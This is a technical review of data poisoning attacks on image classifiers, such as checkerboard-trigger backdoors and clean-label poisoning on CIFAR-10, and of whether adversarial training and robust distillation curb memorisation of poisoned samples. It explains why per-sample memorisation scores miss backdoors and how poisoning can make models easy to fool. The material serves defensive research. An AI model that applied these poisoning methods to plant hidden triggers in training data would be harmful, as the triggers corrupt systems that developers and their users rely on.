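# Adversarial training and adversarially robust distillation as defences against memorising poisoned data

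## Poisoned data, memorisation and adversarial training: the basic terms

Data poisoning means changing or adding training samples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Developers gather much of their training data from the internet and from unvetted contributors, so a stranger can often add samples to a dataset without access to any other part of the training process. Many defences exist for this problem, but adversarial training and adversarially robust distillation were designed for a different one, manipulated inputs to a finished model. Adversarial training protects a model by training it on such inputs, and adversarially robust distillation trains a second model to copy one that already has this protection. Both might still help against poisoned data for a reason related to memorisation, the tendency of large neural networks to fit individual training samples that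 follow no general pattern.

The evidence comes from attacks that researchers mount on their own models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) noted in *Mithridates* that no backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known at the time. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, truck and frog. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, so an attacker who poisons 0.5% of the training set controls 250 images.

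### Kinds of poisoning

The best-known use of those 250 images is a backdoor, behaviour that the model shows only when a trigger is present in its input. For example, the attacker pastes a 3-by-3 checkerboard onto 250 training images and labels them all "bird". The trained model handles ordinary photographs normally but classifies a truck with the checkerboard as a bird. Researchers measure the result using clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test images, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that get the attacker's label. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an attack of this size with such a checkerboard in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. An ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.82%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

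Targeted poisoning has a narrower aim. The attacker picks one input, say a particular photograph of a truck, and wants the model to misclassify that photograph although nobody has altered it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \ell\big(x_t, y_t, \theta(x_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(x) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

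Here $x_p$ stands for the poisoned samples, $x_t$ for the target photograph, $y_t$ for the wrong label the attacker wants it to get, and $\theta(x_p)$ for the parameters that result from training on data that includes the poisoned samples. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate set of poisons, so real attacks take shortcuts. One of them, feature collision, alters training images slightly until their internal representations in a network are close to the target's.

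A third kind of attack, availability poisoning, aims to lower a model's accuracy in general. Some papers call it a delusive attack. It is easier for the victim to notice than backdoors or targeted poisoning, which leave ordinary test results nearly unchanged. As Geiping and colleagues point out, a developer who measures accuracy before release will see that something is wrong.

In dirty-label poisoning, the poisoned samples carry false labels, such as a truck with the trigger labelled "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, and the attacker puts the trigger only on real birds. A person checking the labels won't notice this, but the attack is weaker because a network can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings and has less use for the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 (750 images) in several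 ways. Clean accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% in every case. On test images with the trigger, accuracy fell to 19.90% under one dirty-label attack and to 49.57% under another, but only to 75.58% under a clean-label attack. Attackers can make up some of the difference by first perturbing the birds so that their natural features are harder to use than the trigger. Gao and colleagues include one such attack, called Label Consistent.

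Triggers come in two broad shapes. A patch trigger replaces a small region of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t,$$

where $t$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A whole-image trigger changes the picture everywhere. The simplest version blends in a second picture, such as a cartoon cat, at low opacity $\alpha$:

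$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha\, t.$$

Another version, WaNet, warps the image slightly along a smooth field. The shape of the trigger matters a lot in adversarial training because triggers differ in how many pixels they change and by how much. A 3-by-3 patch changes only 9 of 1,024 pixels but may turn any of them from black to white. An overlay with $\alpha = 0.02$ can change every pixel, but by no more than about 5 of 255 brightness levels.

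### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. The limit consists of a perturbation set, which defines the kinds of change allowed, and a budget $\varepsilon$, which caps their size. The usual choice for images is the $L_\infty$ ball, in which every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, a change of 8 brightness levels, which people barely notice.

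Adversarial training makes such examples afresh against the current model throughout training and fits the model to them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a problem of robust optimisation, and the objective has a minimum over the model's parameters and a maximum over the perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big), \qquad \mathcal{B}(x_i) = \{x' : \|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

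For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner maximum is the highest loss in the ball around $x_i$. Training lowers the sum of these maxima. A model that does well on this objective gives nearly the same output throughout each ball, which is what people mean when they call it smooth.

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

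$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\Big[\, x^{(s)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(s)}), y)\big) \Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which each pixel must change to raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The steps climb the loss, even though the method is called projected gradient descent. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\eta = 2/255$, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, but training typically uses ten. After the last step, the optimiser updates the model's weights on the altered image. Since every step needs its own pass through the network, the procedure takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

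A popular variant is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i) \,\|\, f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big].$$

The classification loss applies to the clean image. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, penalises any change in the model's output inside the ball. A larger $\beta$ makes the output more stable but lowers clean accuracy.

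Both objectives use the labels $y_i$ as given, even when they are wrong. If a truck is labelled "frog", PGD-based training pushes the model towards "frog" everywhere in the ball around that truck. TRADES applies the label only at the centre, but penalises nearby predictions that differ from the one at the centre. Either way, the network has to fit the false label across a region rather than at a single point. It may be unable to do so, and experiments with random labels have tested how far this goes. If it succeeds, though, the whole region takes the false label. The objective alone therefore doesn't settle whether adversarial training helps or hurts.

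A second complication is that a trigger may lie outside the perturbation set used in training, which is the set the protection covers. The faint overlay with $\alpha = 0.02$ fits inside an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, but the black-and-white patch is far outside. Gao and colleagues therefore also consider other perturbation sets, including spatial ones, which shift pixels without changing their values.

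### Knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it its standard form in 2015, mostly as a way to squeeze a large model into a small one. The teacher's raw scores $z_k$ for the classes become probabilities through a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

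These probabilities over all classes are the soft label. Suppose the teacher's scores for an image are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T = 1$ the soft label is about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At $T = 4$ it is 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, so the information that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck now makes up a sizeable part of the target. The student minimises a weighted sum,

$$(1 - \lambda)\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p^{(T)}_{\theta}(x)\big),$$

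in which the factor $T^2$ keeps the gradients of the distillation term at a comparable size when the temperature changes.

The effect of poisoned labels on the student depends on where its training target comes from. With $\lambda = 1$, the dataset's label $y$ is not used. If the teacher was not trained on the mislabelled truck, its soft label for that image will put most of its weight on "truck", and the student is never trained on the dataset's "frog" label. If the teacher learned from the same poisoned data, the student may inherit the error. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) keeps this scheme but trains the student on adversarial examples to match a robust teacher's outputs on the clean images.

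### Memorising one sample

"Memorisation" has several meanings in machine learning. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, collect seven main definitions and complain that some of them measure nothing more than accuracy on the training data. The one that separates memorising from ordinary learning best comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Write $p_i(D)$ for the probability that a model trained on the dataset $D$ gives the image $x_i$ its label $y_i$, and $S \setminus \{i\}$ for the training set $S$ without sample $i$. The memorisation score of that sample is then

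$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_i(S) - p_i(S \setminus \{i\}).$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. The score is how often models trained with the sample give it its label, minus how often models trained without it do. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5. For the truck labelled "frog", models trained with it might answer "frog" 95% of the time and models trained without it 5% of the time, giving a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An ordinary photograph of a truck might score about 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, since models can learn to label it from the thousands of other trucks in the training data.

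Computing the score as defined is impractical at scale. Getting every value to within a standard deviation of 0.1 on 50,000 samples would take about five million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the scores by training 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for the larger ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For every sample, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. Memorisation was common, with about 32% of ImageNet's training images scoring 0.3 or more. It also had some benefit, because removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

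Feldman's theory explains why, and it implies that suppressing memorisation can reduce accuracy. Natural data have a long tail of rare subpopulations, such as a bird species photographed from an odd angle. When exactly one sample from a subpopulation appears in the training set, the learner has no way to distinguish a rare type that will appear again from an outlier or mislabelled image that won't. To get the rare types right, it has to fit the outliers and mislabelled images as well. In one worked case, with 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most frequent has a frequency proportional to $1/i$), about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. This result is for an idealised model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization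 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far arguments of this kind extend to more typical datasets. Even so, a lone poisoned sample can look like a rare but useful one, so a training method that doesn't fit it will probably fail to fit some useful samples too.

### Why the score misses a backdoor

So far we have considered a single poisoned sample, but backdoors depend on repetition. If an attacker puts the checkerboard on 250 images of trucks, frogs and other non-birds, all labelled "bird", then leaving any one of them out of training to compute its score changes next to nothing, because the model still learns the trigger from the other 249. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

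| What training leaves out | Probability of the given label, trained with it | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truck | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| One truck labelled "frog" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| One of 250 triggered images labelled "bird" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| All 250 triggered images | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Judged by the individual score, the triggered images look even more innocent than the ordinary truck. The natural repair is to remove the whole group $G$ at once and average over its members:

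$$\mathrm{mem}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \big( p_i(S) - p_i(S \setminus G) \big).$$

This follows the general approach of Koh, Ang and colleagues in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They define a group's effect as the change in any quantity of interest after retraining without that group. They also warn that removing one point from a cluster may barely change the model, even when removing the whole cluster would change it a lot. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small worked example in which only a point alone in its cluster has any leave-one-out value.

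Adding up the individual scores doesn't recover the group effect either. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that the influence of a coherent group usually exceeds the sum of its members' influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite for near-duplicates, where the sum is too large. These results are compatible because the direction of the error depends on the starting point. Adding a first triggered image to clean data may have a large effect, so summing such first effects counts the same effect many times. Removing one image from a set that has 249 others, which is the kind of change Feldman's score measures, has hardly any effect, so the sum is far too small.

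Feldman and Zhang's random subsets don't solve this, since a random 70% of the data still contains about 175 of the 250 triggered images. An alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a sample's contribution over all the orders in which the samples could be added. In the idealised setting of *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026), where one sample is enough to teach a pattern, the leave-one-out value is exactly zero for every sample that shares its pattern with another, while the Shapley value divides the pattern's value equally among the samples that share it. Each triggered image would get 1/250 of 0.97, or about 0.004, which is above zero but far too small to stand out.

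In a real network a single triggered image is not enough, and a backdoor appears only past a threshold that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the resistance point: the smallest poisoned fraction at which the backdoor's success starts to rise steeply. Near the threshold one image more or less can matter, so "near zero" applies only to attacks well past it. Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so the number of triggered images varied slightly around 250 per model. The models' output on held-out triggered images was still rising with that number, which means that each image still contributed a little. However, they measured the label's margin over the other classes, which can keep growing after the prediction has stopped changing. In a heavier attack on 5% of the data, with about 1,250 triggered images per model,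 the curve was flat, so one more poisoned image made essentially no difference.

The group score is also incomplete, because it covers only the training images themselves. In clean-label poisoning, the triggered images really are birds, and a model trained without them will often still classify them as birds. Removing the whole group can therefore yield a small score even when the backdoor works. A test that covers every case adds the trigger to test images from other classes and compares the attack success rate with and without the group in the training data. This test also measures what makes a backdoor dangerous, which is its effect on new inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the same distinction between targeted attacks, which in their view aim only to make the model memorise, and backdoors, which generalise to inputs the model has never seen.

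Some confusion in the literature comes from different uses of "memorise". In work on extracting text from language models, a passage is memorised if the model can reproduce it, and Wei and colleagues report that repetition makes this more likely. Under Feldman's definition, repetition lowers the memorisation score. Papers on backdoors also describe models as "memorising" a trigger, which in Feldman's terms is closer to learning a rule.

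### The hypothesis and its weak point

The argument for using adversarial training or robust distillation against poisoning is that smoother models have trouble giving a lone point a different label from its surroundings. They should therefore fit fewer odd samples, including poisoned ones.

For a single mislabelled truck the argument is reasonable, subject to Feldman's warning about the drawbacks. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) likewise lists mislabelled data among the points that models memorise most, because nothing else in the training set would lead to their labels. But the claim that poisoned samples are odd does not carry over to backdoors. One image with a checkerboard is odd, but 250 of them with the same label form a very clean regularity, and within the training set the checkerboard may predict "bird" more reliably than feathers do. A smooth model can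 learn this pattern like any other, provided the trigger survives the perturbations used in training.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. In their experiment, pasting hats onto ImageNet cats, with the labels left correct, skewed predictions towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Similar shortcuts exist in data that nobody has attacked. Models trained on the unmodified CIFAR-10 dataset are more likely to call another animal a deer if antlers are added to its picture. A training method that blocked every such shortcut would also stop models from using antlers to recognise deer.

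## What adversarial training memorises and how well it generalises

Researchers can use random labels to test, without an attacker, whether a smooth model has trouble fitting false labels. They replace the labels of ordinary images with random ones, train a network on these images and count how many of the random labels it reproduces. A random label has nothing to do with its image, so the network can fit it only by memorising it. Ordinarily trained networks memorise random labels easily, even when every label is random. Adversarial training makes this harder, because the network must give the random label to every point in the ball around the image.

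### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10, a large residual network, on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They generated adversarial examples using ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, with a budget of 8/255. With true labels, PGD-based training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on clean and adversarial images. With random labels, TRADES again reached nearly 100%, but PGD-based training didn't converge. They found the same difference with other datasets, architectures and perturbation sets. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout made little difference to how much TRADES could memorise.

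The TRADES result shows that a network of this size can fit arbitrary labels to the whole training set and keep them stable under the PGD attack, so being smooth around the training images doesn't prevent memorisation. Smoothness doesn't reveal memorisation either. Dong and colleagues computed several measures of model complexity, including the curvature of the loss around the inputs, and some models trained on random labels came out as simpler than models trained on true labels.

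PGD-based training fails when every label is random, but that failure gives no protection against poisoning, where an attacker might control only 0.5% of the images. When Dong and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of false labels, until training stopped converging. We would expect this growing gap if the network was fitting more and more of the false labels.

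### Why PGD-based training fails to converge

The important feature of TRADES is its separate loss term for the clean image. In the first 25 epochs of training on random labels, accuracy on clean training images began to rise while accuracy on adversarial ones did not. The network first memorised the clean images and only later extended each image's label to the ball around that image. PGD-based training has no clean term, so from the first step the network has to fit adversarial examples that change whenever the weights do.

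Dong and colleagues make this precise with a theorem about gradients. Write $J(\theta) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)$ for the loss that PGD-based training minimises on one image. They assume that moving the input a little changes the weight gradient only a little:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) - \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|_2 \le K \|x' - x\|_p.$$

Then for any two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

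$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta \ell(f_{\theta_1}(x), y) - \nabla_\theta \ell(f_{\theta_2}(x), y)\|_2 + 2\varepsilon K.$$

The extra term $2\varepsilon K$ arises because the gradient of $J$ is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst point in the ball. At $\theta_1$, that point is at most $\varepsilon$ away from the clean image, so its gradient differs from the clean one by at most $\varepsilon K$. The same holds at $\theta_2$, where the worst point may be different, perhaps on the opposite side of the ball, and the two gaps add up to $2\varepsilon K$. As $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ move closer together, the clean term on the right shrinks towards zero, but $2\varepsilon K$ does not. A tiny update to the weights can therefore greatly change the direction of the next update.

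This upper bound allows such jumps but doesn't show that they occur. To check, Dong and colleagues moved a freshly initialised network's weights in a random direction and recorded how the gradients changed. The PGD gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES and clean gradients changed gradually. The theorem also can't be a full explanation, because $2\varepsilon K$ doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, and PGD-based training converges well on true labels. Presumably the gradients of correctly labelled images agree often enough to average out the instability, while those of randomly labelled images don't.

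The most informative experiment is the repair. Dong and colleagues mixed the clean loss back in,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \gamma \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big),$$

and raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. With this schedule, training on random labels converged. At $\gamma = 1$ the objective is exactly that of PGD-based training, so the network ended up fitting random labels under an objective that had defeated it from a cold start. The network always had the capacity to memorise, and the training algorithm decided whether it did. Someone who counted on non-convergence as a defence would be relying on a quirk of optimisation that a short warm-up on clean images might remove.

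### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks also memorise true labels, and this can make them less robust on test data. In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually keep training after the network has fitted all its data without hurting test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 adversarial training experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust error, the error rate on adversarially perturbed test images. It reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on adversarial training images was still falling. This rise, called robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset they tried.

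| Dataset | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

TRADES had the same problem, with its robust error rising from 44.1% to 50.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties, several kinds of data augmentation and different model sizes, but none of these alone did better than stopping early. With early stopping, plain PGD-based training matched TRADES, whose published robust error was 43.4%.

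Dong and colleagues attribute the fall in robust test accuracy during adversarial training to the standard one-hot labels, which put probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and when an attack pushes such an image towards the other class, full confidence in the original label is no longer appropriate. A label that is correct for the clean image can therefore act as noise for its adversarial version. On this account, the network learns the easy images first, and robust test accuracy starts to fall when it begins to memorise the hard ones with their overconfident labels.

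Two findings are consistent with this explanation. First, robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation budget is small, and small perturbations seldom bring an image near a decision boundary. Second, images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for another. For two networks trained from different random seeds, the rankings of training images by adversarial loss had a correlation of 0.85.

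They also developed a remedy that keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, so the network never has to become fully confident about a hard image. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of plain PGD-based training fell from 52.64% at its best to 44.92% at the end. With the remedy, it fell only from 55.79% to 54.83%. This supports the account but doesn't favour it over others, since other methods in the same comparison closed the gap between best and final accuracy about as well. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, left a gap of 4.8 percentage points, which is consistent with the trouble coming from particular images rather than from one-hot labels in general.

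Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) also traces robust overfitting to a mismatch between the label an adversarial example is given and the one it should have. It adds that the error, after rising, falls again with more training. To find the hard images directly, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 models for each of four architectures, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. They then collected the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified at their peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,697 for WRN-28-10. Since the larger networks learned most of the images that the smaller ones got wrong, bad labels can't be the main reason for the failures. Lee and Chung argue that a small network lacks the robust features needed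 to classify these images, so if training continues, it can lower the loss only by fitting noise specific to each image. Soft labels from a teacher can make this problem better or worse, depending on the teacher.

A ResNet-18 stopped at its peak might well leave a single mislabelled truck unfitted, but it would also leave more than 5,000 genuine images unfitted, a tenth of the dataset. Longer training would push the network to fit them all, including the truck.

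Networks also switch from learning to memorising quite suddenly. Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, tracked the loss on individual training images and found that the network abruptly becomes very confident about a group of them as robust overfitting sets in. When they ranked the training images by clean loss and by adversarial loss, the most confident tenth in each ranking overlapped by about 90%, even though PGD-based training never shows the network the clean images. A network that memorises perturbed versions of a poisoned image is therefore likely to memorise the original image with its label too.

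### Mislabelled and rare images

The evidence so far suggests that adversarially trained networks memorise a lot, but Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, report that robust training avoids fitting label noise. They assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained a convolutional network on it. Ordinary training fitted every image. Adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, left 997 training images misclassified, and 994 of those had randomised labels.

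Of the 997 training images that the robust model failed to fit, 994 were noise, but the model still fitted most of the noise. About 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images received random labels. If one random label in ten is right by chance, roughly 8,100 labels were false. The robust model failed to fit at most 994 of these, so it must have fitted about 7,100, or 88%. It would probably also have fitted a few mislabelled digits added by an attacker.

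Sanyal and colleagues also found images in the standard datasets whose original labels are wrong, and neither PGD-based training nor TRADES fitted any of them. However, they seem to have found these images by looking through the robust models' training errors, so they would have missed any mislabelled images that the robust models did fit.

Their evidence on rare images is stronger. They took the CIFAR-10 training images that an ordinary model classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not, and looked up their memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's data. The scores were clearly higher than those for the class as a whole. They also found pairs of near-identical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the robust model got both wrong and the ordinary model got both right. Feldman's theory predicts this loss. In the same experiments, as the perturbation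 budget grew, clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% and then 81.62%, while training accuracy fell from 99.98% to 97.23% and then 86.03%.

A theorem in the same paper explains why robustness and memorised noise conflict. Suppose the data are concentrated in $N$ small balls of radius $\rho$, each containing only one true class. The balls together hold a share of at least $c_1$ of the data, and each has a probability of at least $c_2/N$. Now flip each training label with probability $\eta$. If the number of training samples is at least

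$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2} \log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels can be fooled on at least a share $c_1$ of test inputs by perturbations of size $2\rho$. The reasoning is short. With that many samples, each ball almost surely contains a mislabelled training point. Any two points in a ball are within $2\rho$ of each other, so an attacker can move any test input in the ball onto the mislabelled point, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. With 100 balls, $c_2 = 1$, 1% label noise and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 samples are enough.

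The theorem applies to any model, but only when the data are dense enough that every input has mislabelled points nearby. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that a linear classifier can fit noisy labels under adversarial training and still come close to the best possible clean and robust error, provided the perturbations are moderate. In contrast, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) presents a setting in which fitting noise makes the adversarial error grow very large, even though the true underlying model is robust. It is an open question which result better describes a deep network trained on photographs.

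Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that someone could poison a dataset with label noise to make models trained on it easy to fool with adversarial examples. This would be hard to detect from ordinary test accuracy.

### Membership inference

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) seems to contradict the claim that robust models memorise less. It studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given sample was in the training set. The simplest attack guesses "member" if the model's confidence in the sample's correct label is above a threshold. A variant perturbs the sample adversarially before checking the confidence. The tests used equal numbers of training and test images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

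For CIFAR-10 the better of the two attacks gave the following results.

| Training | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.01% | 57.43% |
| PGD-based, budget 2/255 | 100% | 93.74% | 66.54% |
| PGD-based, budget 4/255 | 100% | 91.19% | 72.43% |
| PGD-based, budget 8/255 | 99.99% | 87.25% | 75.67% |

The model leaked more about its training data as the perturbation budget grew. At 8/255 it classified 96.08% of adversarially perturbed training images correctly but only 46.61% of perturbed test images, and an attacker can exploit a gap of that size. Song and colleagues also measured something close to memorisation in a small experiment. They removed ten training images, one per class, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those images dropped, then repeated this until they had covered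 60 images. Removing the images lowered the robust network's confidence more than the ordinary network's.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used a stronger attack called LiRA, which compares a model's behaviour on a sample with that of many reference models trained with and without it. Against PGD-trained models, LiRA identified 20.29% of the training images on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images, and it identified 67.23% on CIFAR-100. They give no figures for ordinary training, so the results don't show how much of this leakage adversarial training adds. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that such evaluations overstate the danger because they target overconfident models and assume that the attacker can tune thresholds on data that would normally be unavailable.

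Luo and Li also found that some of this memorisation can be removed with little loss of accuracy. They added a penalty on the spread of losses across samples, to reduce differences in how the model handles high-loss images and the rest. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images identified fell from 20.29% to 12.39%, while clean and robust accuracy each fell by about one percentage point.

### How both results can hold

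Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how well the models fit their training data. The PGD-trained network of Song and colleagues reached 99.99% clean training accuracy, so it misclassified about five of the CIFAR-10 training images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model of Sanyal and colleagues reached 86.03%, so it misclassified about 7,000. The two studies used different architectures and perturbation sets, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a network can't have memorised the labels of images it still gets wrong.

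Song and colleagues' own data support this explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they tested training methods that come with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. These methods are so demanding that the networks fitted the training set poorly. One network reached only 75.13% training accuracy, and membership inference against it was right 50.58% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 57.12% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, they gave similar methods a smaller training set that the network could fit, and membership inference became easier than with ordinary training. With PGD-based training, larger networks also fitted the training data more closely and leaked more membership information.

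The two papers also measure different things. Sanyal and colleagues count the training images whose labels the model fails to reproduce, which made up under 2% of the training set in the MNIST experiment. Membership inference detects differences in confidence across all the images. A robust model can fail to fit a small group of odd images and still be much more confident on the other training images than on new ones.

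Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied what happens to rare images when the network is big enough to fit them. They called a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, which covers about 40% of the dataset. Adversarially trained networks eventually fitted almost all of these images. This raised clean accuracy on the matching atypical test images to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed around 10% throughout training.

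Fitting the atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained without the atypical images had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images, compared with 85% and 44% when all of them were included. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, and compare the effect of these images to that of poisoned samples. They found no such harm under ordinary training. One possible reason is that an adversarially trained network relies on more meaningful features, so memorising the apple-like plate also changes the features it uses to recognise apples. If so, adversarial training might make a mislabelled image harder to fit but more harmful once fitted.

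These experiments suggest that adversarial training is less likely to fit a single odd sample when the network is small, the perturbation budget is large or training stops early. A large network trained to the end will probably memorise the sample, and may depend on it more heavily than an ordinarily trained network would.

### Three meanings of better generalisation

Papers often state that adversarial training improves or harms generalisation without saying which kind. The term may refer to clean accuracy on ordinary test images, robust accuracy on perturbed ones, or accuracy on data that differ from the training data, such as data from a new task or images in a different style. Adversarial training affects these three differently.

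Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost almost 8 percentage points. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) is one recent attempt to reconcile clean and robust accuracy.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, showed that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable if robustness is not the aim. They first confirmed the loss on ImageNet, where training only on adversarial examples lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. They attributed this to clean and adversarial images having different statistics. Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. If a batch mixes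 the two kinds of image, the layers compute values that suit neither.

The AdvProp training method gives a network two sets of normalisation layers. Clean images pass through the main set and adversarial images through an auxiliary one, while both kinds train all the other weights. After training, the developer discards the auxiliary set. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 percentage points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. A cruder approach, training on adversarial examples first and on clean images afterwards, brought B7 to 84.8% but made B3 slightly less accurate than ordinary training did.

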